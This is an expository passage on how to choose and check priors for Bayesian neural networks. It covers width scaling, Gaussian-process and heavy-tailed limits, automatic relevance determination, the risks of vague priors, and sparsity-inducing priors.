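Gelman and colleagues argue that we can only judge a prior together with the likelihood, because its effect depends on the measurements. They imagine 75 trials with an unknown chance of success. If 40 trials succeed, most reasonable priors give nearly the same answer. For example, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, another common default, give success rates that differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If all 75 succeed, the choice may matter a great deal. The uniform prior then gives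 an average failure rate of 1.3% and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.66%, a twofold difference that could be important to someone deciding whether a machine is safe.

Gelman and colleagues suggest asking whether a prior could generate the kind of data we expect to see. Designers can investigate this by simulation, and the question makes sense even if the prior doesn't represent anyone's beliefs.

Choosing a prior with the likelihood in mind is cheating if the designer simply copies the data into the prior. Suppose a study gives an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, and the researcher decides afterwards that 0.3 was plausible all along. A prior centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would reduce the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.14 and move the estimate from 1.5 to 2.1 standard deviations above zero, without any new evidence. Neal accepts that designers may need to try a model,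 find a mistake and revise the prior, but warns that the data would count twice if they influenced the revision too much.

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) describe the prior as "really part of the model" and argue that researchers should test the whole model against data. They report meeting Bayesian statisticians who had no interest in doing so because they believed that Bayesian models are subjective by definition and so cannot or should not be tested. This view can protect a bad prior from criticism.

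In their own research, they modelled how income affected voting in the 50 American states. Their first model let each state have its own overall leaning but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. They tested it by plotting the fitted curves against the survey responses, and the graphs showed that this assumption was wrong. Once they let the effect vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The first model is equivalent to the second with a prior that gives zero probability to any variation in the effect of income. No posterior from the first model could have revealed that variation, so they had to compare the model's fit with the data to find the problem.

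Neal also insists that priors are not "arbitrary", and shows how a prior can fail a test before any data arrive. In the separating-line example, he wanted a line's distance from the origin to be equally likely to take any value up to three. His first prior picked each line's closest point to the origin uniformly from a disc of radius three. A plot of sampled lines showed a sparse region in the middle. Only one ninth of the disc's area is within a distance of one from its centre, so only one ninth of the lines passed that close, instead of the third he had intended. He fixed the prior by making the distance itself uniform. Neal's first prior contradicted his clear belief about the lines even though the problem had only two continuous unknowns, and such errors are surely easier to make in a network with thousands.

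Neal tests a prior against beliefs about lines or functions, and Gelman and Shalizi test the model against observations. A designer of a neural network needs both tests, because checking against data is of little use for inputs far from any observation. Two priors may fit the observed cases equally well but give very different predictions elsewhere, and choosing between them then requires outside knowledge.

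### Where the designer's knowledge still counts

Outside knowledge is most useful when the data are weak, and the number of observations can be a poor guide to whether they are. In the study of daughters, a sample of three thousand is large for measuring a difference of 5 percentage points or more, but far too small for measuring a difference of a tenth of a point. Gelman and colleagues also point out that building a careful prior takes effort, which may be wasted when the data already answer the question.

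Even with plenty of data, a designer has to know the units of measurement. In the network with one hidden unit, most of the rise or fall happens over an input range of about 2/|u|, where u is the input weight. If u has a standard Gaussian prior and x is a length in metres, the curve typically changes over a few metres. If the same lengths are recorded in millimetres and the prior stays the same, the curve changes over a few millimetres and looks like a sudden step. Rescaling the inputs avoids the worst mismatches, but the designer still has to judge how quickly the real function could change.

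Physical constraints are another source of knowledge. A chemist who knows that a concentration cannot be negative can have the network predict its logarithm, which gives negative concentrations a probability of zero. Cromwell's rule permits this because a negative concentration is impossible by definition. The belief that a drug's effect never falls as the dose rises is less certain, so it is better to make functions that violate it improbable than to forbid them.

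Some knowledge is hard to express through the architecture or the scale of the weights, but a designer may be able to build it into the prior by giving more probability to networks whose outputs agree with it. The designer's beliefs then concern the function's behaviour, which an expert in the subject can have an opinion about. *Position* presents the use of domain knowledge as an advantage of Bayesian methods over penalties that designers add afterwards when training on small data sets, and Sam and colleagues (2024) have worked on priors of this kind.

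## How do a network's size and structure limit the functions it can learn?

The number of hidden units and the pattern of connections can exclude functions before the designer puts any prior on the weights. A small network cannot represent most functions, and some connection patterns rule out whole families of functions at any size. Making the network larger removes the first limit but also changes the prior over functions, so the designer has to adjust the prior on the weights at the same time.

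### Neal's case for large networks

A network with three tanh units can represent only functions that are a constant plus three S-shaped curves, so choosing one rules out all other functions in advance. Neal gives the example of predicting how fast trees grow from climate, soil type, genetics and disease control. We have no reason to think a simple formula captures all the ways these factors interact. A network with enough hidden units can approximate any reasonable function as closely as we like, so Neal recommends using as large a model as the computer can handle.

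Neal argues that a Bayesian neural network should not be made smaller just because data are scarce. The model should express what we believe about the problem, and measuring only 30 trees does not make tree growth simpler. The usual advice is to use a smaller network because a large one may fit the noise, but this is mainly a danger when training keeps only the single setting of the weights that fits best. A Bayesian neural network averages over all the settings that fit well, and the wiggles on which they disagree tend to cancel. Neal fitted a network of 100 hidden units to ten noisy observations of a cubic curve with a bump in it. The average of 20 functions from the posterior was smoother than some of the individual functions.

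Wilson and Izmailov make the same case with a chart of monthly airline passenger numbers. They ask whether the reader would fit a straight line, a cubic, or a polynomial of degree 10,000. Most audiences pick one of the first two for fear of overfitting. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the third represents our beliefs most honestly, because it includes the other two as special cases, so some setting of its coefficients must describe reality at least as well as either of them.

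This argument only works if the prior over functions remains sensible as the model grows, which it does not when every weight has a standard Gaussian prior.

### The width scaling rule

In a network with one hidden layer, the output at a fixed input x is f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is the value of hidden unit j. The offset b has variance σ_b². The N output weights vⱼ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ_v². The average of hⱼ² under the prior is V, the same for every hidden unit.

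Each term vⱼhⱼ has mean zero. Its variance is σ_v²V, because the output weight is independent of the hidden unit's value. The terms for any two units are uncorrelated, because their output weights are independent and average zero. The variances therefore add up:

Var f(x) = σ_b² + N σ_v² V

V does not depend on the width N, so the second term grows in proportion to N unless σ_v² shrinks in proportion to 1/N. To keep the output's variance steady as N grows, the designer has to make σ_v proportional to 1/√N.

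Suppose that V is 0.5, which is what tanh units give when the sums fed into them have a standard deviation of about 1.3, and leave out the offset b. The standard deviation of the output is then:

| Standard deviation of each output weight | 100 hidden units | 10,000 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 71 |
| 1/√N | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1/N | 0.07 | 0.007 |

If the true function stays between −1 and 1, the unscaled prior on the largest network gives the output at any one input only about a 1% chance of falling in that range. The prior scaled by 1/√N gives it an 84% chance. The last row shows the opposite mistake, where weights that shrink too quickly leave a prior that nearly rules out everything except flat lines. Adding units makes this worse.

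In a deep network the problem compounds from layer to layer. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) say in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that it is common to put a standard Gaussian prior on every parameter, whatever the network's size. They calculate that for a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this prior gives the output a standard deviation of around 1,000 when the input is zero. A rough calculation for ReLU units, which pass on half of the squared signal on average, gives a similar size. Each further layer multiplies the variance by about 25, so four steps multiply the standard deviation by 5⁴, or 625. People usually rescale their data to have a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all of this prior's probability lies on functions hundreds of times too large.

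The remedy is to set the variance of each weight in every layer to a constant divided by the number of inputs to that layer. Foong and colleagues add that an unreasonable prior combined with poor approximate inference might still give useful uncertainty estimates, but these would have little to do with the exact posterior. A designer who sees good results from an unscaled prior therefore can't be sure that the prior produced them.

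### The Gaussian process limit

With scaled weights, f(x) is a sum of many small independent terms, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs, so the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process. Neal showed this in the 1990s. Araújo and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, prove a general version for one hidden layer. The weights don't need to be Gaussian. They have to be independent, with mean zero and finite variance, and the output's variance has to be finite. If the output weights have variance ω²/N, the limit is a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance

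Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(x) h(x′)]

where h is the value of one hidden unit and the average is over the prior on the weights feeding into it. This covariance describes the prior completely, which makes it possible to see what kinds of function a very wide network favours.

The activation function, the curve that each hidden unit applies to its input, strongly affects how smooth a network's functions are. Neal reports that with a smooth activation such as tanh, the correlation between the outputs at two nearby inputs a distance d apart is roughly 1 − d², up to constants. With a step function it is roughly 1 − d. If the output has a standard deviation of 1 and we set the constants to 1, moving the input by 0.01 typically changes a smooth network's output by about 0.014 and a step network's by about 0.14. A curve drawn from the smooth network's prior soon looks straight as we zoom in,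 while one drawn from the step network's prior stays jagged at every scale.

ReLU units never output negative values, so E[h(x) h(x′)] can't be negative either. The prior for one hidden layer therefore can't encode the belief that a high value at one input makes a low value at another more likely, although it still allows functions that behave this way.

Araújo and Gonçalves suggest mixing blocks of hidden units with four different activations instead of choosing just one. In the limit, the covariance is a weighted average of the four activations' covariances, and the data can help set the weights. They caution that different mixtures may be hard to tell apart in a finite sample, so the prior on these weights may still matter.

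Gaussian processes also make the posterior easier to compute. In regression with Gaussian noise, exact predictions need only matrix operations, although the computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations. The limit can describe a network of modest size well. Foong and colleagues sampled the posterior of a network with 50 hidden units by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and compared its predictions with those of the limiting Gaussian process. On a small problem with two clusters of data, the two sets of predictions were almost indistinguishable.

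### What the limit gives up

In the infinite-width limit of a network with Gaussian weights, every output weight shrinks to zero, so no single hidden unit has a noticeable effect. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022) quotes Neal's observation that such units "do not represent 'hidden features'" of the data. For example, in a very wide network that recognises animals, the Gaussian prior makes it practically impossible for one unit to detect stripes and count strongly towards both zebras and tigers. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, describe this as an inability to adapt to the structure of the data, and they consider such adaptation key to the success of deep learning.

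The infinite-width limit also removes any link between a network's outputs. Two outputs share hidden units, but their output weights are independent and average zero, so the outputs are uncorrelated. In a narrow network, they still depend on each other, because both tend to be far from zero when the hidden units have large values. This dependence disappears as the width grows, because the outputs become jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian quantities that are uncorrelated are independent. For example, a very wide network that predicts a drug's effects on the liver and kidneys learns nothing about the kidneys from data on the liver, even if the designer is convinced that the two effects are related.

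### Heavy-tailed weights

Neal's alternative was to draw the output weights from a heavy-tailed distribution. A distribution is stable if the sum of N independent draws from it, divided by a suitable factor, has the same distribution as a single draw. The factor is N^(1/α), where the index α is greater than 0 and at most 2. The Gaussian has α = 2, so the factor is √N. The Cauchy has α = 1, so its width has to shrink in proportion to 1/N. The derivation above does not apply to the Cauchy because its variance is infinite.

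With Cauchy output weights, a few hidden units remain important however wide the network becomes, although most of the weights are smaller than they would be with a Gaussian prior. In a network with N hidden units, if the weights are Cauchy with width 1/N, the chance that at least one exceeds 1 in size is about 47% for both 100 and 10,000 units. If they are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√N, the chance is about 10⁻²¹ for 100 units and about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰ for 10,000.

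The Gaussian prior still allows some functions with large features, because many units with small weights can combine to produce one. But the units would have to be coordinated, which may be very improbable under a prior that treats them as independent. Heavy-tailed priors can also restore the dependence between outputs if the weights leaving each hidden unit tend to be large or small together, although the outputs remain uncorrelated. Neal found the most interesting effects in networks with two hidden layers, using Gaussian weights into both layers and very heavy-tailed weights into the output.

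Der and Lee (2005), in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, proved that networks whose output weights follow a stable distribution converge to a stable process as their width grows. *α-stable convergence of heavy-/light-tailed infinitely wide neural networks* extends such results to the hidden layers of deeper networks. Part of its motivation is that the weights of well-known trained image classifiers have heavy tails. But the paper also notes that ordinary training can produce heavy tails. This weakens the evidence for a heavy-tailed prior, because the trained weights may reflect the training method as much as the problem.

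Heavy tails also make the posterior harder to compute, because the formulas for Gaussian processes no longer apply. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this problem for networks with one hidden layer. Researchers were still working on the problem almost three decades after Neal proposed these priors, which may help explain why so many people keep using Gaussian weights.

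### Networks of finite size

Real networks are finite, and their priors have heavier tails than the Gaussian limit even when every weight is Gaussian. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived the exact distribution of the output at a single input for networks without offsets. The simplest case is a linear network, in which the hidden units pass on their inputs unchanged. If it has one hidden layer of width n and one output, the output is distributed like the sum of n/2 independent Laplace variables. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, and its tails fall off exponentially, much more slowly than a Gaussian's. At width 2, the probability of an output more than five standard deviations from zero is about 1 in 1,200, compared with about 1 in 1.7 million in the Gaussian limit.

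The tails of the output's distribution become heavier as the network gets deeper or narrower. This fits the bounds that Coulson and Wells derived, in which extra layers weakened the pull on distant observations. A single narrow layer is enough to make the tails heavier. A linear network with hidden layers of 100, 2 and 100 units behaves more like a uniformly narrow network than a wide one. A ReLU network's output distribution is a mixture of the distributions for linear networks of smaller widths, because some of its units are switched off for any given input.

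Whether a prior nearly rules out a function depends on the prior's tails, so the Gaussian limit can mislead a designer about the functions they are worried about. Other researchers had calculated corrections to the limit for large but finite widths, but Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that these corrections miss the heavy tails. Their own result covers one input at a time, so it describes how large the output might be but not what shapes the function can take.

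Approximate inference can also rule out possibilities that a finite network and its prior allow. Foong and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a common form of variational inference that treats all the weights as independent Gaussians. They proved that on certain lines between two inputs p and q, the variance of the output at any point near the middle is at most the sum of the variances at p and q. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data on either side of the origin, it can be at most 0.14 at points between them that are closer to the origin, however wide the gap. Changing the prior cannot remove this limit, which the exact posterior does not have.

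With two or more hidden layers, the approximation can in principle represent any pattern of means and variances, but in experiments the fitting procedure often failed to find a good one. So even with a broad prior, the predictions can have far too little uncertainty between observations.

### Neal's experiments

In one set of tests in his 1995 thesis, Neal trained networks of different sizes to predict a robot arm's position from its joint angles. With priors designed to reach a sensible limit as a network grows, the large networks gave good results even though the data set was small. Neal took this as confirmation that a Bayesian designer need not restrict a network's complexity to suit the amount of data.

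Neal also tried the Boston housing data, a standard test for predicting house prices in different neighbourhoods. These tests did not isolate why large networks did well, because the Bayesian networks also averaged over many settings of the weights and learned their hyperparameters from the data. Either could have helped as much as the networks' size or the scaling of their priors. The experiments are also three decades old, and the networks were tiny by current standards. The results do show that a large network with a well-scaled prior need not overfit a small data set, which many people doubted at the time.

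### Support and inductive bias

The argument for size concerns which functions are possible, but a designer also has to consider which are probable. Wilson and Izmailov define a model's support as the range of data sets to which it gives a probability above zero, and its inductive bias as the way it distributes probability among them. Taken literally, this definition of support is too broad, because a straight line with Gaussian noise added could produce any set of observations. The distinction is clearer if we apply it to the functions before noise is added.

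Wilson and Izmailov argue that a model can be flexible and still strongly favour simple functions. Gaussian processes with a standard smooth covariance, for example, can approximate almost any function but give simple ones much more prior probability. They showed that a Gaussian process can fit images with random labels perfectly, just as large neural networks can, and still generalise well when the labels are correct. The ability to fit random labels therefore doesn't show that a model gives them high prior probability. They would even want a model of images to give purely random labels some probability, however small, if someone honestly believes such labels are possible.

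The number of parameters is a poor guide to a network's support, because a network with millions of weights can still be connected in a way that rules out the true function. It is also a poor guide to the inductive bias, because changing the scaling rule can shift the expected outputs of the same network from around 70 to below 1.

### Hard and soft constraints

Convolution is the best-known way to build a preference for certain functions into a network's structure. Suppose a layer turns a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels into another grid of the same size. If every output depends on every pixel, the layer has 784 × 784 weights, or about 615,000. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of pixels, say 3 by 3, and uses the same nine weights at every position.

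We can describe a convolutional layer as a fully connected layer with an extreme prior, under which the weights on pixels outside the window are certain to be zero and the weights inside it are certain to be the same at every position. This prior gives many functions a probability of zero. If a network consists of such layers followed by an average over all positions, moving a pattern around the image does not change the output, apart from effects at the edges. This helps with recognising cats, but it can be a problem on medical scans, where the same bright patch may be normal in one organ and alarming in another. If nothing else in the image reveals the location, the network cannot learn the difference from any number of scans.

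The fully connected layer with independent weights has the opposite problem. If the weights that play the same role at ten different positions are independent standard Gaussians, the probability that all ten lie within 0.3 of each other is about 1 in 65 million. The true function may treat all the positions alike, and this prior nearly excludes the most direct way of doing so, which is to use similar weights at every position.

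A soft constraint avoids both extremes. The designer can write each weight as a shared value plus a small deviation specific to its position, with a standard deviation of 1 for the shared value and 0.1 for each deviation. The ten weights then lie within 0.3 of each other about half the time. Larger differences remain possible, since the weights at two given positions differ by more than 0.5 with a probability of about 1 in 2,500. About 80 observations are enough to overcome this low prior probability if each one adds 0.1 nats of evidence.

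Marc Finzi, Gregory Benton and Andrew Gordon Wilson developed this idea in 2021 as residual pathway priors. Each layer is the sum of a constrained part and an unconstrained part, and the prior gives higher probability to small values of the unconstrained part. They found that these networks matched fully constrained ones when a symmetry was exact and outperformed them when it was only approximate. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* applies the same principle to a polynomial by penalizing higher powers more strongly.

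Soft constraints have drawbacks. The unconstrained part needs its own weights, about 615,000 in the example above instead of nine, and the designer has to decide how small to expect them to be. A hard constraint is still sensible when the symmetry is certain, as it is for some laws of physics. It is also understandable when the computer can't handle a larger model, but the model then excludes some functions for reasons unrelated to their plausibility.

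### Do random networks already favour simple functions?

A network with no special structure still has some inductive bias. Chris Mingard and colleagues have argued that a network with random weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an essay on this research, explains the idea with images of two by two pixels, each black or white. There are 16 such images, so there are 65,536 ways to label the whole set with 0s and 1s. A uniform prior would give each labelling the same probability. In the experiments the essay describes, which included images of handwritten digits, simple functions took up a much larger share of the possible weight settings than complicated ones.

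One commenter on the essay worked out an even smaller case by hand. The network has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, no hidden layer, and an output of 1 whenever a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset is positive. Suppose that the two weights and the offset are each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. There are 16 possible functions:

| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 13/48 |
| 1 if either input is 1 (OR) | 2/48 |
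| 1 only if both inputs are 1 (AND) | 1/48 |
| 1 if exactly one input is 1 (XOR) | 0 |

By symmetry, "always 0" also has probability 13/48, so the two constant functions together have more than half of the total probability. The network is strongly biased toward simple functions, although nobody designed it to be.

Critics mostly dispute the meaning of "simple". Mingard had described the preference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function. Another commenter called this extremely misleading, because the experiments used a different measure that captures only some kinds of regularity. For example, a very short program can check whether the number of black pixels is even, and the essay itself uses this as an example of a simple function. But the network without a hidden layer gives the two-input version, XOR, a probability of zero. Mingard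 agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure, but pointed to a theoretical bound under which a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises. He reported that this bound described the results quite accurately for several measures of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues also argue that ordinary training tends to find the functions produced by the most weight settings. To test this, they compared trained networks with networks drawn at random and kept only if they classified every training image correctly. This procedure, which Neal used to sample separating lines from a posterior, is far too slow for a real network, so they approximated it. The two methods tended to favour the same functions, which would mean that ordinary training behaves somewhat like Bayesian inference. The experiments required retraining networks hundreds of thousands of times, so they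 used small networks and problems, and the essay does not establish whether the results hold at larger scales.

This is further evidence against Gelada and Buckman's suspicion that Gaussian priors on weights give sensible functions no more probability than absurd ones. It is less reassuring for a designer who worries about excluding the true function, because a prior that strongly favors simple functions gives complicated ones very little probability. If the kind of simplicity it favors doesn't match the problem, the true function may start with a tiny probability.

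The preference also depends on the scale of the input weights, so the same architecture can favour smooth functions or rough ones. The designer seldom knows the right scale in advance, so Neal treats it as a hyperparameter with a broad prior.

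## How can a prior leave open what the designer does not know?

A designer who doesn't know how wiggly the true function is can treat the wiggliness as another unknown. The typical size of the weights becomes a hyperparameter with its own prior, which makes the overall prior hierarchical. The data can then favour smooth or rough functions, within the range the designer allows. Making that range enormous can do real damage, however.

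### Learning the scale of the weights

Neal drew functions from networks with 1,000 tanh hidden units. The curves were smooth when the input weights had a standard deviation of 1 and much wigglier when it was 5. Usually nobody knows in advance which is right, so Neal gives this standard deviation, σᵤ, a prior that "spans a few orders of magnitude". He usually does the same for the scales of the output weights and both sets of offsets.

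To draw a network from such a prior, we first draw σᵤ and then draw every input weight using that value. The prior on the input weights is therefore an average over scales:

P(u) = ∫ P(u | σᵤ) P(σᵤ) dσᵤ

The weights are no longer independent, because one large weight makes it more likely that σᵤ and the other weights are large too. Neal recommends hyperparameters as a manageable way to model such dependencies between parameters.

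Leaving the scale of the weights open can greatly reduce the data needed. In the earlier example of 10,000 weights with a typical size of 0.5, fixing their standard deviation at 1 created a deficit that would take about 32,000 observations to make up. Suppose instead that a hierarchical prior allows any standard deviation from 0.1 to 100, with equal probability for each factor of ten. This prior is only about 6 nats behind one that fixes the right value, a deficit that would take about 60 observations to make up at the same rate. The gain for functions is probably smaller, but a designer gives up very little by leaving the scale open.

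Doubling the range to six orders of magnitude would add only 0.7 nats to the penalty. Extreme vagueness therefore does little harm as long as the data can determine the scale.

### Separate scales for groups of weights

One scale for the whole network is rarely enough, because different weights have different jobs. Converting the inputs from metres to millimetres, for instance, means shrinking the input weights but not the output weights. MacKay therefore divided the weights into classes, such as input weights, hidden offsets and output weights, and gave each class c its own constant α_c:

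P(w | α) ∝ exp(−Σ_c α_c Σᵢ∈c wᵢ²/2)

This is a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ_c = 1/√α_c for each class, and α_c is the strength of its weight decay.

In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay compared the marginal likelihoods of about a hundred networks with their errors on test data. The two were closely correlated when the prior suited the problem. When MacKay forced all the weights to decay at the same rate, the correlation was much weaker.

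Neal learns the scales by sampling them along with the weights. MacKay instead picked the values that maximise the marginal likelihood. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian, the best value for a class of weights satisfies

σ² = Σᵢ wᵢ² / γ

where γ is the number of weights that the data determine. For example, suppose a class has 100 weights whose squares add up to 5, but the data determine only 20 of them. The estimate of σ is then √(5/20), or 0.5. Dividing by 100 would give 0.22, which is too small, because the other 80 weights are near zero only because the prior put them there. Both γ and the weights depend on σ, so the program updates them in turn until they settle.

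### Automatic relevance determination

Designers are often unsure which inputs matter. Any finite data set contains chance correlations between irrelevant inputs and the output, and an ordinary network fits some of them even with weight decay. MacKay and Neal's solution was automatic relevance determination (ARD), which gives each input its own scale. In Neal's version, with p inputs and N hidden units, the prior on the input weights has three levels:

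uᵢⱼ | σᵢ ~ Gaussian(0, σᵢ²), for i = 1, …, p and j = 1, …, N

1/σᵢ² | σ* ~ gamma with mean 1/σ*²

1/σ*² ~ gamma

If σᵢ is small, all the weights from input i are small, and the network largely ignores that input. The top-level σ* controls how large the σᵢ tend to be. The designer doesn't have to say which inputs are relevant, only that some may be much more relevant than others.

A single coefficient in a linear regression shows how the data turn an input off. Suppose that the data give an estimate b with standard error s, and the coefficient has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Before seeing the data, we would expect b to vary around zero with variance σ² + s². The σ that makes the observed b most probable is given by

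σ² = b² − s²

or by zero if b is smaller in size than s. An estimate three standard errors from zero gives σ² = 8s², and the prior then pulls it back by only a ninth. An estimate less than one standard error from zero gives σ = 0, which removes the input completely.

Removing the input is a strong conclusion to draw from weak evidence. If the true coefficient is as large as one standard error, the estimate falls within one standard error of zero about 48% of the time, and the method then gives a real effect zero probability. Maximising over a hyperparameter can bring back the zero probabilities that the hierarchical prior was meant to avoid. Averaging over σ, as Neal does, keeps small effects possible. MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, also warned that when there are many hyperparameters, their most probable values can be unrepresentative of the whole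 distribution. He thought this was less of a danger when the inputs' relevances are roughly independent.

The 1993 competition was to predict a building's energy use, and MacKay's entry won by a significant margin. For the first part, entrants had 2,926 hourly measurements of temperature, humidity, sunlight and wind, and of the building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water. They had to predict the last three over the next 54 days. Nobody knew how much of the weather's history was relevant, so MacKay included moving averages over several lengths of time and used automatic relevance determination (ARD) to infer how relevant each one was. Each network had only four to eight hidden units but 28 separate scales and noise constants.

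For heating water, the most relevant inputs were the time of year and the current temperature. Few designers would have guessed that the average humidity over 72 hours was relevant but the current humidity was not.

To measure how much ARD had helped, MacKay took the trained networks and trained them further with only three constants. The error on held-out data from the training period rose by between 5% and 30%. The effect on the competition's test data was less clear:

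| Target | Error with ARD | Error without ARD | Median entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 31.0 |

The networks without ARD would have beaten the median entrant on every target, and they did better than the ARD networks on heating water. So ARD alone can't explain the win. The comparison is rather unfair to ARD, though, because ARD had helped choose the inputs for both sets of networks, which MacKay thought might have been its greatest contribution. Other changes affected the test period. The building turned out to be a university engineering centre in Texas, the students were away for part of the time, and the computer science department had moved out.

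Neal also reported in his thesis that the Bayesian approach was effective at determining the relevance of inputs. In the 2004 tutorial, he showed a Markov chain run for a Gaussian process with four inputs, where the scales of the less relevant inputs moved very slowly. This didn't worry him, because the exact scale of an irrelevant input makes little difference.

### Why a very vague prior is not the safe option

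Neal's thesis includes a study of forensic glass in which a vague prior causes problems. The task is to identify the source of a glass fragment from measurements such as its refractive index and chemical composition, with 89 fragments for training and 96 for testing. Before seeing the data, a reasonable person would think it possible to identify the source from these measurements almost every time, or only most of the time.

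In a classification network, larger weights push the predicted probabilities closer to zero or one. If the network can separate all the training cases, making the weights even larger does not worsen the fit. A vague prior puts most of its probability on very large weights, and therefore on near-certain predictions. This leaves almost no probability for moderate predictability, even though the designer may have thought it most likely.

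A simplified version with two classes shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a network puts all 89 training cases on the right side of its boundary, and that its output for each case has size s. The likelihood is

[1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)]⁸⁹

If the network is 90% certain of each label, this is about 0.00009. It is 0.41 at 99% certainty and 0.91 at 99.9%, and it keeps rising towards one as s increases. The data therefore give no reason to prefer an s of 10 to an s of 1,000, and the prior has to decide between them. Two uniform priors give very different answers:

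| Prior on s | Prior probability of certainty below 95% | Posterior probability of certainty below 95% | Posterior probability of certainty above 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 29% | 0.04% | 61% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.0002% | 99.8% |

The example holds the boundary fixed, so perfect separation is good evidence of high predictability. With a flexible network, perfect separation may only mean that the boundary has bent around each training case. Suppose a quarter of the 96 test cases then fall on the wrong side. A network that assigns 99.9% probability to its predicted class every time has an average log loss of 1.7 nats per case, whereas ignoring the measurements and predicting 50% every time gives only 0.69.

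Vague priors are risky wherever the likelihood levels off like this. It also levels off for input weights, because a tanh unit approaches a step as its input weight grows, and a steep step and a steeper one fit the data equally well if no observation falls on the slope. If the prior on such a weight were completely flat, the posterior would integrate to infinity and so would not be a probability distribution.

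In the blog post *Why won't you cheat with me?*, Simpson explains that if the range of a Gaussian process is shorter than the smallest gap between observations, the data contain no information about how short it is. With hourly temperature readings, for instance, a range of one minute fits as well as a range of one second. Simpson warns that a prior that ignores this limit leads to severe overfitting. The priors he recommends require the designer to specify the shortest range that the data could reveal. Some readers objected that such a prior depends on how the observations are spaced, but a designer can look at the spacing without looking at the measured values.

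#### The gamma(0.001, 0.001) habit

The problem also arises one level up, in the prior on a standard deviation σ. A common habit is to give 1/σ² a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 0.001. The gamma form is convenient to combine with Gaussian weights, and the tiny parameters are supposed to express ignorance. The resulting density for log σ is indeed almost flat over a vast range, but the probabilities are bizarre:

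| Standard deviation σ | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | 98.5% |
| Above a million | 97% |
| Above 10¹⁰⁰ | 63% |
| Below 0.01 | About 1 in 240 million |

Nobody believes that σ, the typical size of a weight, is probably above 10¹⁰⁰. A prior that implies this may do little harm when a group contains thousands of weights that the data determine well, because those weights may bring σ back to a sensible value. When the group is small or the likelihood levels off, the prior can determine the result.

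The prior in the last row nearly excludes very small scales, which is easier to overlook, although a designer would choose this prior to avoid excluding anything. In ARD, the network ignores an input by giving it a small scale. If the units of measurement make an input's values very large, even a scale of 0.01 may not be small enough.

#### Flat priors and overconfidence

In *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) object to flat priors even for a single number. Suppose an experiment gives an estimate one standard error above zero, which most researchers would consider weak evidence. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the true effect is positive is 84%, so the researcher should be willing to bet on a positive effect at odds of 5 to 1. Gelman and Yao argue that anyone who regularly made such bets would lose money. A proper but very wide prior gives nearly the same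 odds.

Their explanation is that people design studies to be just large enough to detect the effect they expect, so true effects are often about the size of the standard error, or smaller. For an estimate one standard error above zero, a Gaussian prior centered at zero with a standard deviation of one standard error lowers the probability that the effect is positive from 84% to 76%, or odds of about 3 to 1. For an estimate two standard errors above zero, it lowers the probability from 98% to 92%.

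Gelman and Yao point out that many statisticians choose a wide prior to "let the data speak" and then draw conclusions stronger than the data support. They also warn that model comparison can depend heavily on details of a vague prior that barely affect the estimates. They do not think a wide prior is always wrong.

Some statisticians have still argued for flat priors in neural networks. *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* proposes a prior that is flat for most of the parameters. The most probable weights are then the same as in ordinary least-squares fitting, so researchers can compare their results directly with non-Bayesian work. They also have fewer unknowns to sample, and they can still report uncertainty and average over several networks. These conveniences may be enough when the data determine the weights well. But a large network usually has many weights that the data barely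 constrain, and a flat prior is a strong assumption about those weights.

### Priors that shrink most weights and spare a few

ARD controls all the weights from an input together. A designer may instead suspect that only a few individual weights need to be large, without knowing which. A spike-and-slab prior expresses this most literally, by making each weight either exactly zero or a draw from a wide distribution. With k weights there are 2ᵏ combinations of zero and non-zero, and Simpson calls such priors basically useless for computation.

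*Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior* (Williams, 1994) prefers a Laplace prior to a Gaussian for neural network weights. After training with this prior, some weights are zero, and the data error is equally sensitive to each of the others. Suppose a single weight has a Laplace prior of scale 1 and is observed with noise of standard deviation 1. Its most probable value is the observation moved one unit towards zero, or zero if the observation is within one unit of it. An observation of 0.8 gives a weight of 0, and an observation of 10 gives 9. The prior pulls large and small weights towards zero equally hard, so a prior strong enough to remove the noise also distorts the weights that matter. The exact zeros occur only in the most probable setting of the weights, and averaging over the posterior gives small values instead.

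The horseshoe prior avoids the constant pull by giving every weight its own scale, λ, as well as a scale τ that all the weights share:

w | τ, λ ~ Gaussian(0, τ²λ²)

λ ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

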